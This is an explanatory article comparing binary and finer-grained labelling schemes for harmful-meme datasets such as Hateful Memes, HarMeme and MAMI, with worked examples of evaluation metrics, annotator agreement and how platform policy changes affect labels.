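# Labelling harmful memes: one binary label, or finer labels for harm, target, role and propaganda technique

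## Memes, harm and the kinds of label

Researchers on harmful content use "internet meme" to mean an image with a short text laid over it. The communication scholar Limor Shifman defined the term more broadly, as a family of digital items that share some content, form or stance and that many users copy, alter and pass on. The survey *Detecting and Understanding Harmful Memes* (Sharma, Alam and colleagues, 2022) starts from Shifman's definition and narrows it to images with text. Most memes are jokes, but some attack people. Social media companies cannot have a person check every post, so they use machine-learning models to find the memes that break their rules.

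Researchers train such a detector on a dataset of memes labelled by human annotators, then test it on other memes from the same dataset by comparing its output with the annotators' labels. If the only labels are "hateful" and "not hateful", the detector learns to give only those two answers, and the test cannot show whether it identified who was under attack or why.

Researchers disagree about how much a label should contain. The best-known dataset, Hateful Memes, labels each meme only as hateful or not hateful. Later datasets label the kind of harm, the group attacked, the role each person or group plays in the meme's story, or the propaganda techniques used. Finer labels take annotators more time and give them more chances to disagree, so they need to be useful enough to justify the extra work and disagreement.

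### Harmless text, harmless image

Memes are harder to judge than sentences because their meaning often depends on the picture and text together. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, illustrate this with the caption "love the way you smell today". The caption alone is a compliment and a photograph of a skunk is harmless, but together they make an insult. Replacing the skunk with roses makes the caption a compliment again. Kiela and colleagues built swaps of this kind into the Hateful Memes dataset and named them benign confounders. These are copies of a hateful meme with the picture or the text changed just enough to make it not hateful. A detector that reads only the text must give the same answer for the original and for the copy with a new picture, so it gets one of them wrong.

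A meme's meaning also depends on its viewers' background knowledge. In *AHA-Memes*, a dataset of Arabic memes, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) give the example of a national flag beside an apparently benign proverb. The combination can become sectarian or xenophobic depending on the histories and stereotypes that viewers have in mind.

An invented meme, milder than much of what these datasets contain, shows a crowded hospital corridor with the caption "They get treated first. We wait." Neither the caption nor the photograph identifies "they". The same caption is a dog owner's joke over a photograph of a vet's waiting room, and it could be a complaint about private patients over the hospital corridor. But if somebody posts the hospital meme in a group that mostly argues about immigration, most readers there will take "they" to mean immigrants, and this example assumes that those readers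 are right.

### Hateful, harmful, offensive, propagandistic

People use these four words loosely, and dataset builders do not all use them in the same way.

*Hateful* has the narrowest definition. Kiela and colleagues define it as a direct or indirect attack on people based on characteristics known as protected categories: race or ethnicity, nationality or immigration status, religion or caste, disability or disease, and sex, sexual orientation or gender identity. They limit "attack" to violent or dehumanizing speech, statements of inferiority, calls for exclusion or segregation, and mockery of hate crime. The definition excludes abuse of a famous person for reasons outside these categories and attacks on groups that perpetrate hate, such as terrorist organisations.

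*Harmful* is a much wider label. *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets* (Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) applies it to any meme with the potential to harm an individual, an organisation, a community or society, and counts defamation and emotional disturbance as harm. One of its examples likens American news networks to China to suggest that the networks censor. The meme attacks no protected category, so it is not hateful, but it could damage the networks' reputation. The paper's definition requires only the potential to harm, but the guidelines for annotators limited the label to memes that were implicitly or explicitly *intended* to harm. This difference matters for the corridor meme, because whoever posted it may sincerely have been complaining about a queue, and it could still feed resentment of immigrants.

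*Offensive* usually refers to insult. In *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2025), it covers content that insults, mocks or attacks, whether or not it involves identity-based discrimination. A meme that calls a politician an idiot is offensive, but under the rules of Kmainasi and colleagues it is not hateful, because the insult does not target a protected category. Papers disagree on whether every hateful meme is also offensive. Pramanick and colleagues treat hateful memes as containing offensive content, while *STEMTOX* (2025) defines an offensive meme as one that uses slurs or derogatory terms but is not hateful.

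*Propagandistic* concerns persuasion. Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes*, define propaganda as communication that aims to influence opinions or actions towards a specific goal through well-defined rhetorical and psychological devices. This definition doesn't require a victim, so a slogan that urges people to get vaccinated can fit it. Even "harmful", the widest of the other three terms, therefore does not cover all propaganda. Sharma and colleagues do list propaganda among the types of harmful meme, but the propaganda they describe promotes causes such as xenophobia and antisemitism.

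Propaganda and hate overlap in memes, but neither category contains the other. For *Propaganda to Hate*, Alam, Biswas and colleagues (2024) took Arabic memes that already had propaganda labels and had one annotator mark the 606 in the test set for hatefulness. About a third of the propagandistic memes were hateful (56 of 171), and 98 of the 154 hateful memes were not propagandistic. With only one annotator, the exact overlap is uncertain, but a great many of the hatefulness labels would have to be wrong for either category to contain the other.

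None of the four labels covers everything the others cover, so if a dataset builder uses only one, a detector trained on that dataset will not be trained to identify what falls outside it.

### The kinds of label, on one meme

A **binary label** is one of two verdicts, in this case "hateful" or "not hateful". The group in the corridor meme qualifies because immigration status is on Kiela and colleagues' list, but it is harder to decide whether the meme is an "attack". One annotator could fairly answer "not hateful", because the caption contains no threat, no comparison with animals and no statement that anybody is inferior. Another could answer "hateful", reasoning that the definition covers indirect attacks and that a complaint about immigrants being treated first is an indirect call to push them down the queue, which is a form of exclusion. Both have read the definition properly, but the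 dataset will keep only one of their answers.

With **multi-class labels**, the annotator picks exactly one of three or more values. Pramanick and colleagues use an ordered set: harmless, partially harmful and very harmful. The corridor meme probably belongs in the middle class, which gives an unsure annotator an option between the extremes. The classes need not form a scale. Alam, Hasnat and colleagues (2024), in *ArMeme*, sorted Arabic memes into propaganda, not propaganda, "other" and "not a meme". Because each meme gets only one value, the definitions must not overlap, and this can produce odd results. *STEMTOX* has the classes hateful, dangerous, offensive and normal, where "dangerous" means likely to make an audience condone or join in violence. The corridor meme has no slur, so it is not offensive. An annotator who also sees no attack and no risk of violence has to label it "normal".

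In a **multi-label scheme**, a meme can have any number of labels from a fixed list. Dimitrov and colleagues use a list of 22 propaganda techniques, at least two of which fit the corridor meme. One is appeal to fear or prejudice, which includes building support on preconceived judgements. The other is causal oversimplification, which means assuming a single cause where there are several, for instance by shifting blame onto one group. The caption leaves out staff, beds and the urgency of each case, which also affect hospital queues. Dimitrov and colleagues did not ask annotators to decide whether a meme is propaganda, because that would require knowing its author's intent.

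The smallest multi-label scheme, from *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026), has two labels. *Incivility* is a rude or dismissive tone, and *intolerance* is content that threatens democracy and pluralism, such as prejudice, segregation or stereotyping that disqualifies a group. Either can occur without the other. The corridor meme, for example, is intolerant but civil in tone, because it has no profanity or insult. Annotators also had to name the subtype. The corridor meme fits awkwardly because the nine kinds of intolerance include racism, religious intolerance and offensive stereotyping, but none is specific to immigrants.

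**Hierarchical schemes** arrange labels in levels, and the answer at one level determines the next question. Kmainasi and colleagues have annotators decide first whether a meme is hateful. If it is, they choose one or more attack types: mocking, incitement, dehumanization, slurs, contempt, inferiority, exclusion or "other". If it is not, they choose from humor, sarcasm and "other". This scheme is also multi-label, a property independent of being hierarchical. An annotator who finds the corridor meme hateful would probably add "exclusion". An annotator who does not has to choose "other", since the meme is neither funny nor clearly sarcastic, and the labels then include nothing about immigrants or any grievance. Annotators who narrowly disagree on the first question can therefore give the same meme very different labels.

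Pramanick and colleagues also use two levels. Once a meme counts as harmful, annotators record whether its target is an individual, an organisation, a community or society at large. The corridor meme's target would be labelled a community, which is correct but not very informative, since the same label would cover a religion or a village.

**Entity-level labels** attach to a person, group, organisation or country in the meme rather than to the whole meme. The simplest kind marks who is attacked. *DISARM* (2022) had annotators list every entity that a meme harmfully targets, because there can be several. In the corridor meme the target is immigrants, though a strict annotator might add the hospital.

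Other entity-level schemes record how the meme's author portrays each entity. In *IRON-Meme* (Bollici, de Giorgis and colleagues, 2026), annotators identify the social groups in a political meme, mark each as ingroup ("us") or outgroup ("them"), and give each one or more roles. Heroes protect others and restore order. Villains evoke fear and hatred, and the audience usually expects them to be punished. Victims are innocent and need protection or rescue. Under this scheme, the corridor meme has immigrants as the outgroup and villain, "we" as the ingroup and victim, and no hero.

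The word "victim" can mean two things here. In ordinary speech, the victim of a nasty meme is whoever it attacks, in this case immigrants. As a role label, "victim" means whoever the meme's author *presents* as suffering, in this case the people waiting. The portrayed victim and the target are often opposite parties, so a detector that confuses them reverses the meme's meaning.

### Scores and agreement

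Researchers test a detector by comparing its answers with the annotators'. In an invented example, a detector examines 100 memes for two techniques: smears, which are attempts to damage a reputation, and causal oversimplification. The annotators found smears in 60 of the memes and causal oversimplification in 5.

| Technique | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Correctly left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
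| Smears | 48 | 16 | 12 | 24 |
| Causal oversimplification | 1 | 1 | 4 | 94 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all answers that are right. For causal oversimplification it is 95%, the same score a detector would get by never flagging anything.

*Precision* is the share of the detector's flags that are right: 48 of 64 for smears, or 0.75. *Recall* is the share of the memes with the technique that the detector finds: 48 of 60, or 0.80. A detector can buy either at the expense of the other by flagging less or more, so researchers usually report *F1*, the harmonic mean of the two, which is low whenever either one is low:

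$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For smears F1 is 0.77. For causal oversimplification, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.2, it is 0.29.

Content moderators often care more about the two error rates. The *false negative rate* is the share of memes with the label that the detector misses (12 of 60 for smears, or 20%). The *false positive rate* is the share of memes without the label that it flags (16 of 40, or 40%).

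With several labels, researchers have to choose how to combine the scores. A *micro-average* pools all the counts before computing F1, which gives 0.75 here because smears supply most of the cases. A *macro-average* takes the mean of each label's F1, which gives 0.53 because the rare technique counts as much as the common one. The two averages can differ widely. Dimitrov and colleagues tested a baseline that labelled every meme "smears", and on a scale of 0 to 100 its micro-averaged F1 was 29.04 and its macro-averaged F1 was 3.12.

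*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the main measure that Kiela and colleagues recommend for Hateful Memes. Many detectors give each meme a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a meme counts as hateful. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen hateful meme scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect (many papers print these as 50 and 100). AUROC therefore measures how well a detector ranks memes, regardless of the threshold chosen.

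All of these scores treat the annotators as right. *Inter-annotator agreement* is a check on that, and raw percentages flatter it. Suppose two annotators each call 10 memes out of 100 hateful, and 5 of those are the same memes. They agree on 90 of the 100. But two people who handed out 10 "hateful" labels each at random would agree on about 82. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

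where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Zero means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction bites on real data too: two of the annotators in the study by Herrmann and colleagues gave the same incivility label to 71% of memes, for a kappa of only 0.39.

*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to more than two annotators, and *Krippendorff's alpha* also handles missing answers and, in some versions, partly matching sets of labels. For the same *ArMeme* annotations, Alam and colleagues report an average observed agreement of 0.755, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.529 and an alpha of 0.528. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial".

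When a meme can have several labels, two annotators can partly agree, so researchers must also decide how to measure partial agreement. Kmainasi and colleagues treat each attack type as a separate yes-or-no question, compute kappa for each type and pair of annotators, and average the results. Bollici and colleagues report, among other measures, the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of labels that annotators share divided by the number that any of them used. If one annotator marks the corridor meme with appeal to prejudice and causal oversimplification, and another marks only appeal to prejudice, their Jaccard index is 0.5. This is not equivalent to a kappa of 0.5, because kappa corrects for chance agreement and the Jaccard index does not.

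## The case for one hateful-or-not label

Kiela and colleagues, who made the binary label standard, offer the best argument for it. They worked at Facebook AI and built Hateful Memes around the company's constant need to decide which posts stay up. They considered a third value for the label and rejected it. They also included benign confounders, the dataset's most useful feature, which are much easier to make with two values than with twenty.

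### Four phases of annotation

Kiela and colleagues note that their definition of hate resembles Facebook's rules at the time. Applying it takes some knowledge of the world. For example, the exception for attacks on terrorist organisations does not cover equating such an organisation with people of a race or ethnicity. The team hired an annotation company rather than using a crowdsourcing site, and the annotators had four hours of training and three pilot runs with feedback.

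In phase 1, the team filtered more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States, first cutting them to 162,000 memes by dropping duplicates and images that weren't memes. Annotators then removed memes that weren't in English, contained slurs, or broke other rules, such as those against nudity and calls to violence. They excluded slurs because a slur is hateful over any picture, so a meme containing one can't be used to test whether a detector uses the caption and the picture together. About 46,000 candidates remained. For each, annotators searched Getty Images for a replacement picture that kept the meme's meaning, and they discarded the meme if they found none.

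In phase 2, annotators laid the original caption over the Getty picture. Facebook had a licence to share Getty's pictures with researchers, but it could not have got one for memes by unknown authors. The drawback is that the dataset consists of reconstructed memes.

In phase 3, other annotators rated each new meme from 1 to 3, where 1 meant definitely hateful, 2 not sure and 3 definitely not hateful. (Kiela and colleagues write that three annotators rated each meme but, in the next sentence, that they collected five ratings.) The majority normally decided the label. If the ratings were badly split, say two 1s and three 3s, an expert decided, and if the experts disagreed too, the team dropped the meme. The published dataset therefore leaves out the middle rating. A 2 meant that the annotator was unsure, not that the meme was mildly hateful, and the team used it to find memes that needed another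 look.

Phase 4 produced the benign confounders. The finished dataset has 10,000 memes, and annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each, or about 4,500 hours in all.

These choices make the binary label look more workable than it would be in a moderator's queue, because they removed the slurs and the memes on which experts could not agree. Even so, the raters' kappa was only 0.68.

### Confounders need a verdict to flip

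An annotator who makes a benign confounder only has to edit the meme so that its label changes from hateful to not hateful. After replacing the skunk with roses, the annotator checks the result by asking again whether the meme is hateful.

Finer labels make it less clear when the annotator has finished. On the three-step scale of Pramanick and colleagues, a swap might take a meme from very harmful to partially harmful, and someone would have to decide whether that counts as a flip. The same question arises with 22 propaganda techniques, where a new caption could remove an appeal to fear but add a smear. In the corridor meme, "They get treated first. We wait.", replacing the public hospital with an expensive private clinic makes "they" mean rich patients. Under the binary label this is a clear flip, because wealth is not a protected category, but under a role scheme the meme still has a villain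 and a victim, and only the villain's identity has changed.

These swaps make up 40% of the test set, split evenly between confounders with a new picture and confounders with a new text. Another 40% of the memes are hateful only through the combination of picture and text, 10% are hateful through one of the two alone (nearly always the text), and 10% are random harmless memes. In total, half the memes are hateful.

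These proportions limit the accuracy of a detector that reads only captions. A hateful meme and its copy with a new picture have the same caption, so the detector can't get both right. If every such copy has its own original in the test set, the detector gets at least a fifth of the set wrong and can't exceed 80% accuracy. The text-only model that Kiela and colleagues trained reached 62.8%.

A detector can classify confounders correctly without understanding how picture and text relate. A rule could give the skunk one point and the caption one point, add them, and call a meme hateful when it has two. This rule gets the original and both copies right. A test would catch it only by also including harmless memes that combine a suspicious picture with a suspicious caption. In practice, adding has not worked well. Kiela and colleagues averaged the scores of an image model and a text model and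 got 63.2%, hardly better than text alone. Guo, Zhang and Zeng (2026), in *GatedCLIP*, averaged the picture and caption representations from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, and put a single linear layer on top. The AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. Weak training probably explains part of this low score, since a text-only model does better.

The image and text are also hard to separate because the caption is printed on the picture. In *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025), a CLIP detector that received only the image scored an AUROC of 79.6, against 63.0 for one that received only the text. This is probably because CLIP can read some of the caption from the pixels, so the "image-only" detector had access to text too.

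Later work has extended the idea while keeping the yes-or-no label. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) collects 9,895 memes and records for each whether the cue that changes the label is in the text, the image or both, with a written reason. It treats hate, harm and sarcasm as three separate binary tasks, so in each one a cue either changes the label or doesn't.

### Why not a middle class?

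Some earlier work on hate speech used three classes: hateful, offensive and normal. Kiela and colleagues objected that this makes the boundary between hateful and offensive unclear and the classification "less actionable". A moderator who learns that a post is "offensive" still doesn't know whether to remove it.

The murkiness of the middle class is a weaker argument for a binary label than it looks. Dropping that class reduces the disputed boundaries from two to one, but annotators must still label the difficult memes as hateful or not hateful, and having fewer classes doesn't make that distinction any clearer.

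Annotation effort is a better argument, although the 27 minutes per meme overstate it. Much of that time went on finding pictures, rebuilding memes and writing confounders, and a further question about a meme the annotator has already read would add far less. The main difficulty is getting enough examples of each label. Kiela and colleagues' validation set has 500 memes, half of them hateful, and only ten of the hateful ones (4%) call for exclusion. If a detector finds seven of those ten, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. If it finds 175 of all 250 hateful memes, its measured recall is also 70%, but the margin of error is only about six points either way. For a fixed budget, one broad label gives a much more precise measurement than a dozen narrow ones.

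A binary label also makes comparison easier. Researchers can reduce almost any dataset of harmful memes to a yes-or-no question, then run one detector on all of the datasets. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with six datasets in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*. The datasets cover general hate, misogyny, Covid-19 and American politics, among other topics.

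But "yes" does not mean the same thing in each dataset. Mei and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA, an open vision-language model, on Hateful Memes and tested it on HarMeme, Pramanick and colleagues' Covid-19 dataset. Its AUROC was 61.9, compared with 91.4 when fine-tuned on HarMeme itself and 71.4 without any fine-tuning, so training on Hateful Memes made it worse at predicting HarMeme's labels. Some of this drop must come from the change of topic, but the datasets also apply different rules. Hateful Memes labels whether a meme is hateful and HarMeme whether it is harmful, and a model trained on a bare "yes" has no information about which rule was used.

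Kiela and colleagues also used finer labels. In an appendix, they sorted the hateful memes in the validation set by protected category and type of attack to show what a detector would have to recognise. Race or ethnicity came up in 47.1% of these memes, religion in 39.3% and gender in 14.8%, and one meme could fall under several categories. They gave each meme exactly one attack type, most often comparison with criminals (17.2%), negative stereotypes (15.6%) or mocking hate crime (14.0%).

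The appendix also reports details that the binary labels don't show. Two per cent of the attacks, or about five memes, are slurs, which phase 1 was supposed to have removed. One meme attacks people for their socioeconomic class, which is not in the definition, though it may also attack a listed group. Neither finding matters much for the scores.

The same difficulty comes up when researchers look for labelling mistakes. An error analysis in *Disentangling Hate in Online Memes* (2021) describes likely noise in the dataset. An obviously hateful meme is labelled hateful, while similar memes showing a running Black man are labelled not hateful. Some of those labels may be annotators' errors and others may belong to benign confounders, which are made to resemble hateful memes, but the binary label alone does not show which are which.

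### Scores from 2020 to 2026

The best detector that Kiela and colleagues tested in 2020 was Visual BERT COCO, a network that processes regions of the picture together with the words of the caption. It classified 69.5% of the test memes correctly. A separate group of trained annotators labelled the same test set and got 84.7% right, with each of ten batches between 83% and 87%.

Models have now closed that gap. The highest score comes from *KID* (2026), in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash first describes the meme and adds background after each thing it names. After "Pepe the Frog", it might add that far-right groups often use the character. A smaller open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then classifies the meme using both the image and the description. *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same small model on background from Wikipedia before training it to classify memes,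 then gave it extra training on the memes where its predictions were least certain. Mei and colleagues' method, LMM-RGCL, trains a model to separate each meme from similar memes with the opposite label. *EVL-MCoT* (2026) has a model write arguments for and against the meme being hateful before a classifier decides.

| Detector | Source | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual BERT COCO, 2020 | Kiela and colleagues | 69.47 | 75.44 |
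| Trained annotators, 2020 | Kiela and colleagues | 84.70 | – |
| LMM-RGCL, 2025 | Mei and colleagues | 82.1 | 91.1 |
| SHIELD, 2025 (larger pooled test set) | *Unpacking Hateful Memes* | 80.12 | 87.51 |
| EVL-MCoT, 2026 | *EVL-MCoT* | 75.88 | 79.25 |
| ProKDA, 2026 | Xu and colleagues | 83.50 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a few examples | *KID* | 85.27 | 88.37 |
| KID, 2026 | *KID* | 85.35 | 93.24 |

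The top two rows can fairly be called "level with trained annotators" on accuracy. With 1,000 test memes, the margin of error is about two points, and KID is 0.65 points above the human figure. KID's reported accuracy is also the best of six settings, which used zero to five background notes per meme and scored between 83.40% and 85.35%. Newer general-purpose models may well do better, but they are difficult to test. Xu and colleagues left out closed models such as OpenAI's because safety filters may block answers about the worst memes. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *ExPO-HM* that OpenAI's server blocked over 30% of their requests.

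The table also weakens the claim that a binary benchmark makes systems easy to compare. Researchers test on different parts of the dataset. The SHIELD experiments pooled three parts, totalling 3,140 memes, on which an older detector called HateCLIPper scored an AUROC of 80.8. Mei and colleagues give it 85.5. According to *Unpacking Hateful Memes*, some earlier systems' published scores were also inflated because their makers used the test set to choose the best version of the model. Reported scores for the 2020 baseline differ too. The *EVL-MCoT* comparison lists Visual BERT COCO at 64.73% accuracy, nearly five points below Kiela and colleagues' figure. It also lists a detector called MOMENTA with an accuracy of 69.2 and an AUROC of 61.3, while Mei and colleagues have those two numbers the other way round. Gaps of a point or two between papers therefore mean very little, though the rise from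 about 70% to about 85% is far too large to be explained by these inconsistencies.

A high score on reconstructed memes doesn't guarantee a high score on real ones. In *Memes in the Wild*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) took models trained on the Facebook dataset and tested them on memes from Pinterest. The models relied on text-recognition software for the captions, and its mistakes lowered their performance. Many of the memes were also screenshots of conversations or text on a plain background. Current vision-language models read text in pictures far better than the models in that study, but the variety of formats is still a problem for any dataset built from captions over stock photographs.

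### Can a platform act on a verdict?

Removal is a yes-or-no decision, so Kiela and colleagues' word "actionable" would justify a single label if moderators did nothing else. But under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service must normally send a user a statement of reasons when it restricts their content because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms. Restrictions include removing a post, showing it to fewer people, cutting off payments and suspending the account. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, disclose any use of automated tools, identify the law or contract term the service relied on, and explain why the content falls under it. It must be as precise and specific as the circumstances reasonably allow.

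With only a "hateful" label, a platform can name its hate policy but cannot explain why the meme falls under it, and may not even know whether to cite a law or a contract term. The EU's 2008 framework decision on racism and xenophobia obliges member states to criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. It does not list sex, sexual orientation or disability, which are on Kiela and colleagues' list. Many national laws go further than the EU minimum, so whether the platform can cite a law depends on the country and on the group attacked, which the binary label does not record.

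This is a problem for binary labels only in systems that remove memes automatically. Article 17 puts the duty on the platform, and it does not prescribe a list of attack types or require a detector to produce the reasons. If the detector only selects memes for human review, the reviewer can write the explanation, and one score per meme is enough to build the queue. If software removes the meme by itself, the system also has to generate the reason, and nobody can measure how often that reason is right without labels for the targeted group and the type of attack.

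In ExPO-HM, Mei and colleagues argue that human moderators want those details too. They cite a finding by Agostina Calabrese and colleagues that structured explanations make moderators faster. They also point out that companies train annotators with a policy manual that spells out the violations, rather than with raw examples marked yes and no. Kiela and colleagues similarly spent four hours teaching annotators a definition, but published only the yes-or-no labels.

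Defenders of the binary label can reasonably reply that a wrong reason may be worse than none. ExPO-HM scored an F1 of 81.1 on the hateful-or-not question for Hateful Memes, but 75.6 on the type of attack and 77.2 on the target. The first score is a macro-average and the others are micro-averages, so they are only roughly comparable. Asking for explanations can also make the hateful-or-not verdict less accurate. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to explain before answering, it got 72.0% right, compared with 75.6% when they trained it to answer directly. ExPO-HM shows that better training can overcome this loss, so the problem lies in the training method and is not a reason to leave finer labels out of a dataset.

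### When the rule changes

A verdict depends on the rule being applied, and platforms change their rules. In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, replaced its hate speech policy with one on "hateful conduct". Among other changes, it deleted the line banning comparisons of women to household objects and began allowing claims that people are mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation.

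The deleted line matters for Hateful Memes, where "dishwasher" is among the ten most frequent words in multimodal hate because of memes that equate women with the appliance. The word is even more frequent in the confounders that keep the caption but change the picture. If Meta wanted to bring the dataset into line with its new policy, the hateful-or-not labels wouldn't help it find the memes to reconsider, since a woman as a dishwasher and an ethnic group as vermin are both labelled "hateful". Labels for group and attack on each meme, like those other researchers later added, would let someone quickly find every meme marked "gender" and "comparison to object".

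The general point is easy to put formally. Let $c$ stand for the component labels of a meme, such as the group and the attack, and let a rule $r$ turn them into a verdict of 1 or 0. The old dataset contains only

$$y = r_{\text{old}}(c).$$

If a new rule depends only on the labels in $c$, anyone who has $c$ can compute $r_{\text{new}}(c)$. With only $y$, this is possible only if the new rule treats all the formerly hateful memes alike and all the others alike, in which case the rule has hardly changed. The old labels still save some work if the new rule is strictly narrower, because every "not hateful" label stands and people need to reread only the memes labelled hateful.

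Component labels also help when two rulebooks in force at the same time differ. Under Kiela and colleagues' definition, the corridor meme can count as hateful. Meta's policy protects immigrants only from the most severe attacks, which do not include calls for exclusion. The labels "immigration status" and "exclusion" give the right verdict under either rulebook, while the label "hateful" works only under the first.

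Remapping fails when the new rule separates memes that share an old label. Kiela and colleagues' appendix has a single attack type for mental or physical inferiority. Meta's 2025 policy still bans calling gay people stupid but allows calling them mentally ill, and both claims would get that same attack type and the same protected category. The policy also allows arguments for excluding people from certain jobs, such as teaching, because of their sexual orientation, if the argument is based on religious belief. Labels for group and attack type don't record why the speaker holds a view, so an annotator would have to look at the memes again.

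Using component labels to apply a new rule also fails when the new rule is wider than the old one and annotators described only the memes they had found hateful. Kiela and colleagues labelled hateful memes by the group attacked and the type of attack, but did not give the other memes these labels. If a platform decided to protect people from attacks on their social class, the memes it needed would mostly be among the "not hateful" ones, which have no component labels to search.

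## The case for labelling the kind of harm and the group attacked

A year after the Hateful Memes dataset came out, Mathias, Nie and colleagues added some of the labels it lacked (*Findings of the WOAH 5 Shared Task on Fine Grained Hateful Memes*, 2021). For a competition at WOAH, the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms, they asked professional moderators to go back over the memes marked hateful and record which group each one attacks and how. Other researchers had different questions, such as what form a meme's misogyny takes, how much harm it could do, or whether a harmless meme is a joke or sarcasm.

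### Five groups and seven kinds of attack

Mathias and colleagues argue that social media companies have to find, rate and remove hate without stifling open discussion, and that a detector must learn more than a yes-or-no label to help with this in real settings. Labels such as "religion" and "dehumanizing" would also supply much of the explanation a platform has to give when it removes a meme.

Three moderators labelled each hateful meme with any number of protected categories and attack types, or answered "not sure", and a majority vote decided which labels stayed. Of the 3,007 hateful memes in the training set, 1,078 attack a religion, 1,008 a race, 746 a sex, 325 a nationality and 255 people with a disability. Immigration status is on Kiela and colleagues' list but has no category of its own. For the corridor meme, "They get treated first. We wait.", the moderators would have to file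 immigrants under nationality, although the meme doesn't point to any particular country.

Kmainasi and colleagues later used the same seven attack types for Arabic memes, with nearly the same definitions. The two collections have very different mixes:

| Attack type | Meaning | Hateful Memes training set (Mathias and colleagues) | AHA-Memes (Kmainasi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanizing | presenting a group as subhuman | 1,318 (44%) | 347 (19%) |
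| Inferiority | claiming a group is worth less than others | 658 (22%) | 103 (6%) |
| Inciting violence | calling for harm to a group | 407 (14%) | 456 (25%) |
| Mocking | joking about, belittling or disparaging a group | 378 (13%) | 1,007 (54%) |
| Contempt | expressing intensely negative feelings about a group | 235 (8%) | 175 (9%) |
| Slurs | using prejudicial terms for a group | 205 (7%) | 341 (18%) |
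| Exclusion | advocating or justifying a group's exclusion or segregation | 114 (4%) | 17 (1%) |

The percentages are shares of the hateful memes. Part of the difference must be real, since Kiela and colleagues had annotators rebuild memes over stock photographs, while Kmainasi and colleagues took theirs directly from social media. But the definitions are also open to interpretation. Almost any hateful meme belittles or disparages somebody, so annotators who read "mocking" literally could apply it to nearly all of them, while annotators who keep it for plain ridicule will use it far less. The counts therefore don't show how common each kind of attack is online.

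Slurs appear despite Kiela and colleagues' filter, perhaps because Mathias and colleagues define them broadly, as prejudicial terms used to refer to, describe or characterise a group.

Even the label for the group attacked depends on how a scheme defines its categories. In the relabelled validation set, the moderators marked religion in 95 of 246 hateful memes (39%), about as often as Kiela and colleagues had. But they marked race in only 78 (32%), whereas Kiela and colleagues had marked race or ethnicity in 47%. Mathias and colleagues define race by physical characteristics and don't mention ethnicity, so a meme about Jews that Kiela's team counted under both headings may have been counted only under religion the second time.

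### Four kinds of misogyny

Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues (2022), in *SemEval-2022 Task 5*, kept to one target, women, and divided up the attacks. Their competition is better known as MAMI, for Multimedia Automatic Misogyny Identification. It has four overlapping types:

- *Shaming* insults women for their bodies or, in the broader of the two definitions given, for their behaviour or personality.
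- *Stereotype* assigns women a fixed role or set of traits, such as housework.
- *Objectification* treats a woman as an object.
- *Violence* shows violence against women or calls for it.

One training example demands a sandwich and warns the woman not to make the speaker ask twice. It has every label except shaming.

The team looked for memes of these types on Twitter, Reddit and meme sites. They searched anti-feminist communities, threads about women and discussions of famous women such as Michelle Obama. Crowd workers labelled 15,000 memes. The team released 10,000 of them for training and 1,000 for testing, and half of each set was misogynous. Three people first decided whether a meme was misogynous. If they thought it was, they picked its types and rated its misogyny from one to three stars. The released files include the types but not the stars. In *MAMITA*, Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues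 later searched for the same four kinds of misogyny to build an Italian dataset of 1,880 memes. Domain experts and 232 crowd workers labelled every meme independently.

The best argument for the four types comes from the mistakes that competitors made. On the yes-or-no question, at least three quarters of the 65 teams missed the same 12 of the 500 misogynous memes (2.4%). When 41 teams labelled the type, at least three quarters of them failed to mark violence on the same 32 of the 153 violent memes (21%). Typical examples put a neutral caption on a picture of a bruised woman, or a caption recommending beatings on a neutral picture. A system could therefore detect misogyny well but often miss violence, which a moderator would want to know about when deciding what to review first.

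The types are less help when systems flag harmless memes as misogynous. At least three quarters of the teams made this mistake on 109 of the 500 harmless memes. Some of the 109 expressed feminist ideas, and more than a third contained words such as "kitchen" or "dishwasher". Harmless memes have no type, so nobody can use the labels to find out what the systems mistook for misogyny.

The top score was 0.834 for the yes-or-no question and 0.731 for the types. The two scores are averaged differently, and the second overstates how well the systems identified the types. Muti, Korre and Barrón-Cedeño (2022), in *UniBO at SemEval-2022 Task 5*, scored 0.710 on the types by the official measure, close to the top. Their F1 for finding each type was only 0.49 for shaming, 0.56 for stereotype, 0.58 for violence and 0.67 for objectification. The average, weighted by how common each type is, was 0.59.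 The official score is probably higher because it also gives credit for correctly leaving a label off.

General-purpose models were also worse at identifying the type of misogyny than at detecting misogyny. Gavit, Mazumder and colleagues (2025), in *On VLMs for Diverse Tasks in Multimodal Meme Classification*, prompted several open vision-language models without training them on MAMI. The best weighted F1, out of 100, was 77.65 for misogyny and 38.92 for its type. They then had the models describe each meme and trained small text models on the descriptions. This raised the best score for types to 58.47, but the best score for misogyny only to 79.45.

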